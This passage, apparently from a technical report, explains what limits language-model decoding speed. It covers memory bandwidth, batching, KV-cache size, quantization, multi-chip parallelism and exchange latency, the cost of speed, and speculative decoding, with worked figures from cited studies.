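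Zheng and Meister argue that people can pursue only one line of thought at a time, although their senses process a great deal in parallel. That makes it reasonable to compare one person with one running model. But it doesn't make a word of inner speech equivalent to a token, because the brain may do a lot of nonverbal work between words.

Writing has the same problem. A mathematician may spend ten minutes on a sentence of 15 words, or 20 tokens. That is one token every 30 seconds, but nobody would call it her thinking speed. Output rate is a poor measure of a model's thinking speed too. Astra's three and a half minutes for a 500-token answer at its highest effort setting come to about 2.4 tokens of finished answer per second, or 107 words per minute, which is slower than a person talks.

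An average typist would need seven minutes to type the same answer, which is about 375 words. A person who already knew what to write would therefore take twice as long as Astra, and someone who first had to think for an hour would take 19 times as long.

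## Memory bandwidth and the time to produce one token

When a language model serves a single user, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the model out of memory. The model consists of billions of numbers called weights. These take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, far more than fits in the small, fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic units. Most AI chips therefore keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor.

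To produce a token, the chip fetches the first layer's weights, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the current token, and feeds the results into the second layer. By the time the chip reaches the last layer, the later weights have overwritten the earlier ones, so it has to fetch all the weights again for the next token. With one request running, the chip uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition.

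### The bandwidth ceiling

This gives a simple upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. One pass reads 35 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so the limit is

3,350 GB per second ÷ 35 GB = 96 tokens per second,

or 10.4 milliseconds per token. Faster arithmetic would not raise it.

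Real systems often fall well short of the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, one request at a time. With one of the models and a short context, the L4, which has 0.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, reached 81% of its limit. The H100 has eleven times that bandwidth but reached only 27% of its limit, so it was about four times as fast.

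Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host computer takes to start many small jobs on the chip for every token. This delay is the same however fast the memory is, so it takes up a larger share of the time per token on a fast chip. When Chen recorded the sequence of jobs once and replayed it as a unit, the H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. But the H100 still ran at about a third of its ceiling, so the host computer can't be the whole explanation.

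Chen used general-purpose software, and commercial services tune theirs more carefully. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports a similar figure for a much larger model, Kimi K2.5. Its calculation best matched 111 benchmark runs with bandwidth set at 30% of the chips' listed value, though this figure also reflects time spent moving data between chips. At 30%, the 70-billion-weight model would produce 29 tokens per second instead of 96.

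### Why the arithmetic units stand idle

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches. In the example, each weight takes two operations and half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calculates that an H100 can perform 591 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With one user, its arithmetic units are therefore busy less than 1% of the time. They could finish the 140 billion operations for a token in 0.07 milliseconds, but the weights take 10.4 milliseconds to arrive.

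The general rule is called the roofline model:

operations per second = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is the number of operations it must perform per byte read before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Among the other large data-centre chips that Yuan and Long list, this ratio ranges from 412 operations per byte for Nvidia's H200 to 626 for Google's TPU v7, so serving one user leaves the arithmetic units of all these chips almost idle.

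Chips have so much arithmetic capacity partly because they also train models and process prompts. Those jobs apply each fetched weight to many tokens at once, which is largely why GPT-6 Astra can read a prompt about a thousand times faster than it writes. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has also been growing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

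### Batching and the KV cache

Providers use the idle arithmetic units by batching requests. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so a second user adds almost nothing to the time spent reading weights. By Yuan and Long's figures, an H100 would need about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units fully busy with 4-bit weights. If the chip had to read only the weights, serving all of those users at once would not slow any of them down.

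However, each request also has data of its own. To relate a new token to the earlier ones, the model needs two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the system stores them in a KV cache and rereads the whole cache for every new token. Its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens in the context × bytes per number,

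where a key-value head is one of the separate sets of keys and values that a layer keeps. For Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, a context of 64,000 tokens (strictly 65,536) takes

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 65,536 × 1 byte = 16.9 billion bytes.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) gives this as 15.75 GB because it uses binary gigabytes. For 32 users with contexts of that length, the caches total 504 GB, more than the model's weights.

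The cache also slows decoding, since its bytes compete with the weights for bandwidth. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the 16-bit cache of a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for about 128,000. Adding these to the 35 GB of weights gives the following ceilings on an H100:

| Requests in the batch | Context of each request | Bytes read per pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
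|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 36 GB | 10.8 ms | 92 | 92 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 46 GB | 13.7 ms | 73 | 586 |
| 32 | 4,000 | 78 GB | 23.3 ms | 43 | 1,375 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 78 GB | 23.3 ms | 43 | 43 |

With 32 users the chip produces 15 times as much text as with one, so each token costs roughly a fifteenth as much, but each user gets less than half the speed. This is one reason a published speed, such as Astra's 45 tokens per second, doesn't show how fast the model could run if an operator gave one user the whole machine.

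The batch also can't grow much further on this chip, because 32 short requests nearly fill the H100's 80 GB of memory. Keeping its arithmetic units busy would take 148. A single user with a 128,000-token context also nearly fills the memory and gets the same 43 tokens per second, but bears the full cost of the chip.

Yuan and Long describe the same tradeoff for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, on a server with eight H100s. It can serve 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, for about $21 per million tokens, or 100 users at 6 tokens per second each, for $9.41. (Their paper argues for a rival type of chip, so its cost estimates may be unkind to Nvidia's, but the tradeoff doesn't depend on the exact prices.)

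With enough memory, a batch can grow until arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the speed. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, reaches this point at about 870 simultaneous requests on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. That assumes prompts of 8,000 tokens and includes the work of processing them. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit is reached at about 130 requests. Once arithmetic is the limit, total output stops growing, so doubling the number of requests halves the speed of each.

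A long context slows generation for a single user more when the cache is large compared with the weights. In the table above, going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the speed by 53%. Davies and colleagues calculate a drop of only 22% for a Llama model of the same size on eight chips, from 486 to 378 tokens per second, because they assume 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, which makes the weights twice as large and the cache half as large as in the table. For Llama 405B, whose weights are much larger, they calculate a drop of 7%.

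### Reading fewer bytes

Quantization means storing weights in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB, so a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second would allow at most 24 tokens per second. Using 4 bits quadruples that limit, but a system benefits only if its software handles the compressed weights efficiently. On the L4, Chen measured 62 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights. One 4-bit software package reduced this to 17 milliseconds, while two others reduced it only to 45 and 59.

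Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a method that compensates for rounding errors as it goes, compresses a model's weights to 3 or 4 bits each with minimal loss of accuracy. The numbers that pass between layers are harder to round. In models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few of these numbers are often about a hundred times larger than the rest, and simple rounding to 8 bits then makes the model much worse. Newer methods keep these outliers at higher precision or rescale them before rounding.

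Model designers can also shrink the KV cache by letting several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values. For 128,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B, which doesn't do this, would need a 68.7 GB cache, while Llama 3 8B, which does, needs 17.2 GB. Patel and Singh say that this sharing preserves most of the quality. DeepSeek's models instead store a compressed version of the keys and values, which makes the cache about ten times smaller than in the original design. According to Epoch AI, this roughly quadruples the arithmetic in attention, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

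Smaller models can run faster. One with 8 billion weights at 4 bits takes up 4 GB, so its ceiling on an H100 is about 840 tokens per second. But a smaller model is usually less capable than a larger one of the same generation. Small models are improving, and Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper ones to match today's best models quickly. Anyone who wants the best model available is still limited to the speed its size allows.

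Mixture-of-experts models divide the weights in most of their layers into blocks called "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of these layers and sends each token through 8, so a token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the system reads 18.5 GB per token instead of 336 GB. Each 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth therefore allows at most 181 tokens per second instead of 10. The system still has to hold all the experts in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

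Most of this saving disappears in large batches, since different users' tokens need different experts. If each token picks its 8 experts at random, a batch of *K* requests uses this share of them in each layer:

1 − (1 − 8/256)ᴷ

One request uses 3% of the experts, 16 requests together use 40%, and 64 use 87%. With 64 requests, the chips must read nearly the whole model in every pass. Davies and colleagues assume that they do so even for one user, and get only 52 tokens per second on eight chips for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same structure as R1. The same bandwidth would allow about 865 tokens per second if the weights were 8-bit and the chips read only the active ones.

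Large batches also use each expert inefficiently. An expert receives on average only one in 32 of the batch's tokens, so Yuan and Long estimate that an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users, instead of 148, to keep its arithmetic units busy. The tokens are also spread unevenly, and the whole batch has to wait for the busiest expert. Davies and colleagues estimate that this expert gets about three times the average number of tokens in a batch of 64. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore fastest when it serves a single user, which is also the most expensive way to run it.

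### Faster memory

The other way to raise the ceiling is to read the same bytes faster. Ma and Patterson list six generations of HBM, from 128 gigabytes per second per stack in 2013 to 2,048 for HBM4 in 2026, and Nvidia now puts eight stacks on a chip. The table shows the resulting ceilings for the 35 GB model when it runs for one user with a negligible context, assuming that the chip achieves all of its listed bandwidth.

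| Nvidia chip | Year | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for 35 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | HBM2E | 2.04 TB/s | 58 tokens per second |
| H100 | 2022 | HBM3 | 3.35 TB/s | 96 tokens per second |
| Blackwell (in the GB200) | 2024 | HBM3E | 8 TB/s | 229 tokens per second |
| Rubin | 2026 | HBM4 | 19.2 TB/s | 549 tokens per second |

Bandwidth per chip has grown more than ninefold in six years, doubling a little faster than every two years. Nvidia had planned a larger increase for Rubin. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that the company listed 22 terabytes per second until September 2026, when it changed the figure to 19.2 without an announcement. At least one supplier's memory may have been fast enough for the original target. Micron has been shipping HBM4 stacks with more than 2.8 terabytes per second each, according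 to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026), and eight of those would provide more than 22.

AMD lists 23.3 terabytes per second for its competing MI455X, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. That would raise the ceiling to 666 tokens per second. But Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary computer memory got cheaper.

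Faster memory also means that other delays take up a larger share of the time per token. Rubin could read 35 GB in 1.8 milliseconds, but Epoch AI's fit to real systems includes a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token for scheduling, communication between chips and similar tasks. With that delay, Rubin would produce 147 tokens per second instead of 549, and even infinitely fast memory would allow only 200. Epoch's figure comes from systems that ran a much larger model across several chips, so the delay on a single chip would probably be shorter.

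## Splitting one model across many chips

Several chips can each hold part of a model and read their parts at the same time, so the memory bandwidth available to a single user grows with the number of chips. One H100 takes 10.4 milliseconds to read 35 GB of weights, and eight take 1.3 milliseconds. The time per token falls less than eightfold, because the chips also have to combine their results hundreds of times for every token, and adding chips doesn't shorten those exchanges.

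### Splitting every layer

Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every layer. In Llama 405B, a token enters a layer as a list of 16,384 numbers, and the first matrix multiplication turns them into weighted sums. If eight chips share the work, each can hold the weights for 2,048 of the numbers and compute that part of every sum. In a step called an all-reduce, the chips then exchange their partial sums and add them up, so that every chip has the totals.

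The chips can't save all the additions for the end, because many of the model's later operations give the right result only when applied to the total. For example, (2 + 3)² is 25, but 2² + 3² is 13.

*SiFAR* (2026) counts two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Llama 405B has 126 layers, so it needs 252 all-reduces per token. Chips can do other arithmetic during an all-reduce when batches are large, but small batches don't provide enough to fill the time. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) notes that every chip then stalls until the all-reduce is complete.

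*flash-comm* (2026) describes a typical workload in which all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds in a decoding step, or 11%. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* reports a share of up to 19% with eight chips, even when the network switch adds up the chips' results. These shares are small partly because the rest of the step is slow. If everything else in the 14.73-millisecond step ran ten times faster, all-reduces would take up 56% of the step.

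Reducing the latency of the links between chips would help more than increasing their bandwidth. For one user, an exchange in Llama 405B involves about 33 kilobytes per chip, which an H100's link can carry in less than 0.1 microseconds. Starting and coordinating the exchange takes nearly all the time. According to Epoch AI, bandwidth becomes the main limit only when an exchange exceeds about 10 megabytes, which would require a batch of 500 or more requests per chip.

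### Splitting the model between layers

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a set of whole layers. With eight chips and 80 layers, the first chip runs layers 1 to 10 and passes the result to the second, which runs layers 11 to 20, and so on. This takes only seven transfers per token, and none of them requires adding up partial results.

However, it doesn't produce any one token faster. Each of the eight chips reads its 4.4 GB in 1.3 milliseconds, but they work one after another, so the token still takes 10.4 milliseconds plus the transfers. While one chip works on that token, the other seven can process other users' tokens, which raises throughput.

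Pipelines are useful mainly for models that don't fit on fewer chips. Epoch AI points out that if a model does fit, running separate copies of it usually works better, since the copies don't have to communicate. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire 80 GB of memory, so it can't read all of that memory for each token at more than about 42 tokens per second. Memory capacity is therefore rarely the constraint.

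For mixture-of-experts models, an operator can also put different experts on different chips and send each token only to the chips that hold its experts. Epoch AI considers this to require much less communication than splitting every expert across chips, because the amount of data sent stops growing once there are more chips than active experts. The token still has to travel to its experts and back in each mixture-of-experts layer, so the delay remains.

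### The time for one token on 128 chips

Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, put these costs into a model called LIMINAL:

time per token = max(compute time, memory time) + exposed delay

The model takes the larger of the first two because a chip can do arithmetic while it reads. "Exposed delay" is time when the chips can neither do arithmetic nor read, mostly because they are waiting for an exchange.

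Their example system has 128 chips, each with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, or 512 in total. For Llama 405B with 8-bit weights and one user, the three terms are:

- compute: 810 billion operations ÷ 288,000 trillion per second = 0.003 ms
- memory: 405 GB ÷ 512 TB per second = 0.79 ms
- exchanges: 126 layers × 3 per layer × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 ms

They assume three exchanges per layer instead of two because they also split the stored context across chips. The total is 1.36 milliseconds, or about 740 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues get 776, which matches the result of the same calculation with model size and bandwidth both in binary units.

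Exchanges between chips already take over 40% of the time, so faster memory has a limited effect. Raising each chip's memory bandwidth 4.8-fold, to the 19.2 terabytes per second of Nvidia's Rubin, would less than double the speed, to about 1,370 tokens per second. Even with unlimited memory bandwidth, the exchanges would limit the speed to about 1,760 tokens per second.

The table shows the speeds that Davies and colleagues calculate for one user with a context of about 4,000 tokens.

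| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

With sixteen times as many chips, Llama 405B runs nine times as fast, but Llama 70B runs only about four times as fast. When Llama 70B is split across 128 chips, they take 0.14 milliseconds to read the model and 0.36 milliseconds to exchange data with each other, so adding more chips would hardly speed it up.

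The row for DeepSeek-V3 assumes that the chips read every expert. In his talk *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam, one of the paper's authors, gives higher figures of 522 tokens per second on eight chips and 2,400 on 128. These are roughly what one would expect if the chips read only the active experts. His figure for Llama 405B, which has no experts to skip, is 780, close to the one in the table. The fastest model in his list, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, uses only 5 billion weights per token and reaches 5,000 tokens per second.

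Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. At that speed, each token must be finished within 100 microseconds. Llama 405B needs 378 exchanges per token, so each exchange would have to finish in 0.26 microseconds even if reading the weights took no time. If each exchange took 0.2 microseconds, 24 microseconds would remain to read the 405 GB of weights, which would require more than 4,000 of these chips. It is hard to see how thousands of chips could complete an exchange that quickly. A model with fewer layers would need fewer exchanges per token, as would an algorithm that produced several tokens per pass.

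### How long an exchange takes

LIMINAL's results depend heavily on the delay per exchange. Davies and colleagues assume 0.2 microseconds for fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 for larger groups, based on the fastest links that hardware designers have demonstrated. Epoch AI gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for a standard all-reduce on a server with eight H100s, even if the chips exchange only a single byte. Putting different delays into the example with Llama 405B on 128 chips gives:

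| Delay per exchange | All exchanges for one token | Speed with 4 TB/s per chip | Speed with unlimited bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 microseconds | 0.08 ms | 1,150 | 13,200 |
| 1.5 microseconds | 0.57 ms | 740 | 1,760 |
| 10 microseconds | 3.8 ms | 219 | 265 |
| 30 microseconds | 11.3 ms | 82 | 88 |

If each exchange between chips took 30 microseconds, 128 chips would be no faster than eight chips with the 0.2-microsecond links that LIMINAL assumes. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, the 128 chips would still be more than twice as fast as the eight. Davies and colleagues likewise found that with today's memory, using many chips helps even if exchanges are slow, but with much faster memory, slow exchanges cancel most of the benefit.

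Real systems also fall short of LIMINAL for reasons other than exchanges. Davies and colleagues timed one matrix multiplication from Llama 405B on a single H100. LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736, because the job took time to start and the chip didn't fetch enough of the weights in advance. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip. For Llama 405B, LIMINAL gave 495 tokens per second and the simulation gave 283. LIMINAL's speeds for the other two models were 1.6 and 2.3 times the simulated speeds. Its figures are therefore better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

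LIMINAL may underestimate speed, though, because it adds waiting time to reading time, and a chip could use the wait to load the next weights into its cache. Epoch AI notes that a single chip's cache is too small for this to matter much, but the caches of 35 H100s could together hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-weight model. If the 128 chips in the example overlapped all their waiting with loading, Llama 405B would run at about 1,260 tokens per second instead of 740.

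### The best number of chips

LIMINAL uses the same delay for 32 chips as for 128. Ege Erdil, who had earlier estimated how many clock ticks a token takes, built a model for Epoch AI in which exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. In its simplest form, with *N* chips, the time per token is

t = 2a(√N − 1) + m/N

The constant *m* is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and *a* is the delay of a single hop between neighbouring chips multiplied by the number of exchanges per token.

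The square root appears because Erdil splits each weight matrix into a grid, so each exchange involves only one row or column of about √N chips. The chips in a row pass their results around a ring, which takes √N − 1 hops to add them up and another √N − 1 to distribute the totals. This layout also requires an exchange after each of four successive multiplications in a layer.

For Llama 70B with 16-bit weights on H100s, *m* is 42.4 milliseconds. At 1 microsecond per hop, *a* is 80 layers × 4 exchanges × 1 microsecond = 0.32 milliseconds.

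| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

(One H100 couldn't actually hold this model, so the first row is only for comparison.) Past 26 chips, each additional chip adds more waiting than it saves in reading, so the model slows down even for an operator with an unlimited budget. The best number follows from setting the slope of the formula to zero:

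a/√N = m/N², so N = (m/a)^⅔

Putting this back into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token:

t = 3 · a^⅔ · m^⅓ − 2a

### Model size and memory bandwidth

For large models, the last term of the formula matters little. Without it, speed is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reading time, which is the model's size divided by the memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth therefore makes the model 26% faster, whereas on a single chip it would double the maximum speed. Halving the bytes per weight also makes the model 26% faster. Halving the delay per hop makes it 59% faster, because the delay has an exponent of two thirds.

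The effect of model size has two parts. More weights take longer to read, and larger models usually have more layers, which means more exchanges. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly does in one well-known family of models, the time per token grows as

(weights^¼)^⅔ × weights^⅓ = weights^½

Speed therefore falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. This applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

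The square-root rule is a surprisingly good fit to the data Epoch AI cites. Google's best times for its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the two larger models. There is less evidence for the cube-root rule. Groq's chips had up to 24 times the H100's bandwidth, which by the rule should make them 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 they were generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

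The rules also suggest that designers can make a model faster by giving it fewer steps in sequence. Most models run the feed-forward network after attention, but PaLM runs them side by side, which can halve the number of exchanges. Halving them in the Llama 70B example would raise the maximum speed from 235 to about 360 tokens per second.

Erdil's full model adds the time to start each job, the bandwidth of the links and the extra delay between servers. It gives Llama 405B a maximum of 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, even with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. LIMINAL gives 776 tokens per second without speculative decoding. The two estimates are for different chips, but the largest difference is in how long the chips take to exchange data. One exchange among the 48 H100s takes about 22 microseconds by Erdil's formula, 15 times as long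 as Davies and colleagues assume.

Newer systems suggest that Erdil's figure reflects the software of the time more than a lasting limit. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decoding step into one continuously running job so that arithmetic, reading and communication overlap. On one server of Nvidia B200 chips, it reached up to 500 tokens per second per user with GLM-5, a model of 744 billion weights. Erdil's maximum for DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size, was 215 on H100s. By his cube-root rule, the B200's higher bandwidth would raise this to only about 290. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but most of the remaining difference probably comes from cutting fixed delays.

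### What speed costs

Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2022 that if chips could exchange data without delay, an operator could increase a model's speed almost without limit by spending more. A matrix multiplication has three dimensions: the requests in the batch, the inputs and the outputs. Cutting each in half gives eight blocks of work for eight chips. Each matrix has only two of the three dimensions, so every chip handles a quarter of each matrix, and reading and sending the data takes a quarter of the time. The speed quadruples, but each token costs twice as much because eight times as many chips work for a quarter as long. An operator could repeat this again and again, with the same effect each time.

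The delay prevents this because it doesn't shrink when each chip has less to do, and it grows when an exchange involves more chips. It can't be zero because signals take time to travel.

In practice, then, speed gets expensive quickly. The cost of a token is

rent per chip-second × number of chips × time per token ÷ batch size

and going faster means using more chips, smaller batches or both. For each speed, Epoch AI searched for the cheapest combination, which traces out a curve of cost against speed. At a rent of $2 per H100 per hour, eight chips with a batch of 58 can serve Llama 405B at 61 tokens per second for $1.31 per million tokens. The maximum of 122 takes 48 chips that serve a single user, which by the same formula comes to about $219 per million. Twice the speed therefore costs 167 times as much.

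Davies and colleagues calculate that slowing Llama 70B by about 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user, would produce nearly 30 times as much text per watt, because the system could then serve many users at once. They also calculate that 128 chips running Llama 405B could serve about 12,000 users at 28 tokens per second each, or one user at 776 tokens per second. Serving only one user would produce less than 1/400 as much text in total.

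How far along the curve a company goes depends on what customers will pay. Epoch AI found that the speeds on the market in 2024 were consistent with a token's value rising with about the cube of its speed, meaning customers would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrived twice as fast. Epoch AI estimated that exponent by fitting its model to what companies offered, without surveying customers.

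Recent benchmarks show a similarly steep trade-off on some chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed results in July 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. On B200 chips, output fell from 255 to 117 tokens per second per chip when each user's speed rose from 75 to 100 tokens per second, so a third more speed made each token 2.2 times as expensive. By the cube rule, customers would pay up to 2.4 times as much for that increase in speed. On the newer B300, output per chip fell only from 247 to 193, raising the cost per token by 28%.

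## Producing several tokens per step

Most of the time needed to generate a token goes to reading the model's weights and waiting for exchanges between chips, and both take almost as long for five tokens as for one. A single chain of reasoning would therefore run much faster if each forward pass produced several tokens. This is difficult because each token depends on the ones before it. Speculative decoding guesses the next few tokens and then checks them, which usually makes a model 1.5 to 3 times as fast for a single user without changing the quality of its text. Diffusion language models generate many tokens at once and can be faster still, but their text is usually somewhat worse.

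### Guessing and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced the method, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) followed a few months later with the same rule for accepting guesses. Besides the large model, the system runs a much smaller draft model. For any token, let *q* be the probability that the draft model gives it and *p* the probability that the large model gives it. One round has four steps:

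1. The draft model writes *k* tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all *k* in a single forward pass, which gives its own probabilities for each position. It can do this in parallel because the guesses already exist, like the tokens of a prompt.
3. Working from left to right, the system accepts each guess with probability min(1, *p*/*q*).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that guess and all later ones, and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, in which each token's probability is proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). If every guess passes, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities, which the same pass has already calculated.

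Each pass of the large model therefore yields between one and *k* + 1 tokens. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a sentence of 38 tokens took nine passes.

### Why the output stays the same

Suppose the next word can only be "cat", "dog" or "fish". The draft model favours "cat", while the large model favours "dog":

| Word | Draft model (*q*) | Large model (*p*) | Drafted and accepted | Added by the redraw | Total |
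|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| fish | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "cat" half the time, and the system accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5, so an accepted "cat" makes up 30% of all draws. Counting every word, the system rejects 30% of guesses and redraws. Only "dog" is still short of its proper share, by the same 30 percentage points, so every redraw gives "dog".

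The same thing happens with any number of words. The chance that the system drafts and accepts a word *x* is

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Call the sum of these chances over all words *a*, the acceptance rate. The system then rejects a guess with probability 1 − *a*. The amounts by which words fall short, max(0, p(x) − q(x)), also add up to 1 − *a*, so dividing by 1 − *a* turns them into the corrected distribution. The total for each word is

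min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 − a) × max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / (1 − a) = p(x).

The proof holds even if the draft model is bad. A bad draft model makes the system slower but doesn't make the text worse, whereas replacing the large model with a smaller one usually does.

In practice the match isn't perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Speculative Decoding* (2026) that outputs sometimes differed even when the model always chose its most probable token. But outputs also varied without speculative decoding. Changing only the batch size made the average length of a Llama model's replies vary between 674 and 737 tokens.

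### Tokens per pass

The first token of a round is certain, because even a rejected guess gets a replacement. A second token appears only if the first guess passes, which has probability *a*, and a third only if the first two pass, which has probability *a*² if the acceptance rate is the same at every position. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

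With *a* = 0.8 and four guesses, this comes to 3.36 tokens. If each of the draft model's guesses takes 5% as long as one of the large model's passes, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the speed-up is 3.36 ÷ 1.2 = 2.8. With *a* = 0.6, a pass yields 2.31 tokens and the speed-up is 1.9.

Longer drafts add little, because later guesses count only if all the earlier ones pass. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, eight guesses give the largest speed-up, 3.1. Even if unlimited guesses took no time to produce, the speed-up would be only 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the acceptance rate. That is 5 at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and 2.5 at 0.6.

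Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, when it translated text and summarised news. They also calculated that even very crude guesses, taken from a table of which word tends to follow which, would have an acceptance rate of about 0.2 for translation. That is enough for a speed-up of 1.25 times with three guesses.

### Cheaper and better guesses

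A separate draft model can take more time than its size suggests. Liu and colleagues paired a 70-billion-weight Llama model with a 1-billion-weight draft model. The draft model was about 1/70 of the size, but each guess took 12.5% as long as a pass of the large model, presumably because the fixed delays in a pass don't shrink with the model. Three guesses thus added 38% to the time for a round. When they paired Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, with a 0.6-billion-weight draft model, three guesses added about 113%. On school mathematics problems, the smaller pair had a higher acceptance rate than the Llama pair (81% against 75%) but gained much less speed.

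Newer methods avoid running a separate model. Medusa adds prediction heads, small layers that use the large model's final internal results to predict several of the following tokens. EAGLE adds a single layer that predicts the large model's next internal features, the numbers it uses to predict tokens, and drafts tokens from those. For the 70-billion-weight Llama model, this layer increases the memory needed for weights by 1.4%. Multi-token prediction also uses extra heads, but developers train them together with the main model instead of adding them later.

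In an early comparison on Vicuna-33B, a chatbot model, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reported speed-ups of 1.8 times with a separate draft model, 2.2 times with Medusa and 2.8 times with EAGLE on one of its tests. Liu and colleagues tested later versions on vLLM, widely used software for serving models. On difficult mathematics and science questions, EAGLE-3 made Qwen3-8B 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast while it reasoned at length. Multi-token prediction made GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast on the science questions.

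GLM's acceptance rate fell from 92% for the first guess to 68% for the second and 38% for the third, so the formula's assumption of a constant rate can be far off. Its developers had released only the first prediction head, which is best at guessing the next token, and the software reused it for the later guesses.

A program can guess some text without a model by finding an earlier place where the last few words occurred and copying what came next. On Qwen's long chains of reasoning, which repeat variables and equations, this made generation 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, about the same as EAGLE-3. When software edits code and most of the output repeats the input, copying can give up to twice the speed-up of EAGLE.

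*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a larger average speed-up, almost fivefold, on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Its system drafts the next tokens while the large model is still checking the previous ones, so the large model spends less time waiting. It was 30% faster on average than the best existing methods.

### Large batches

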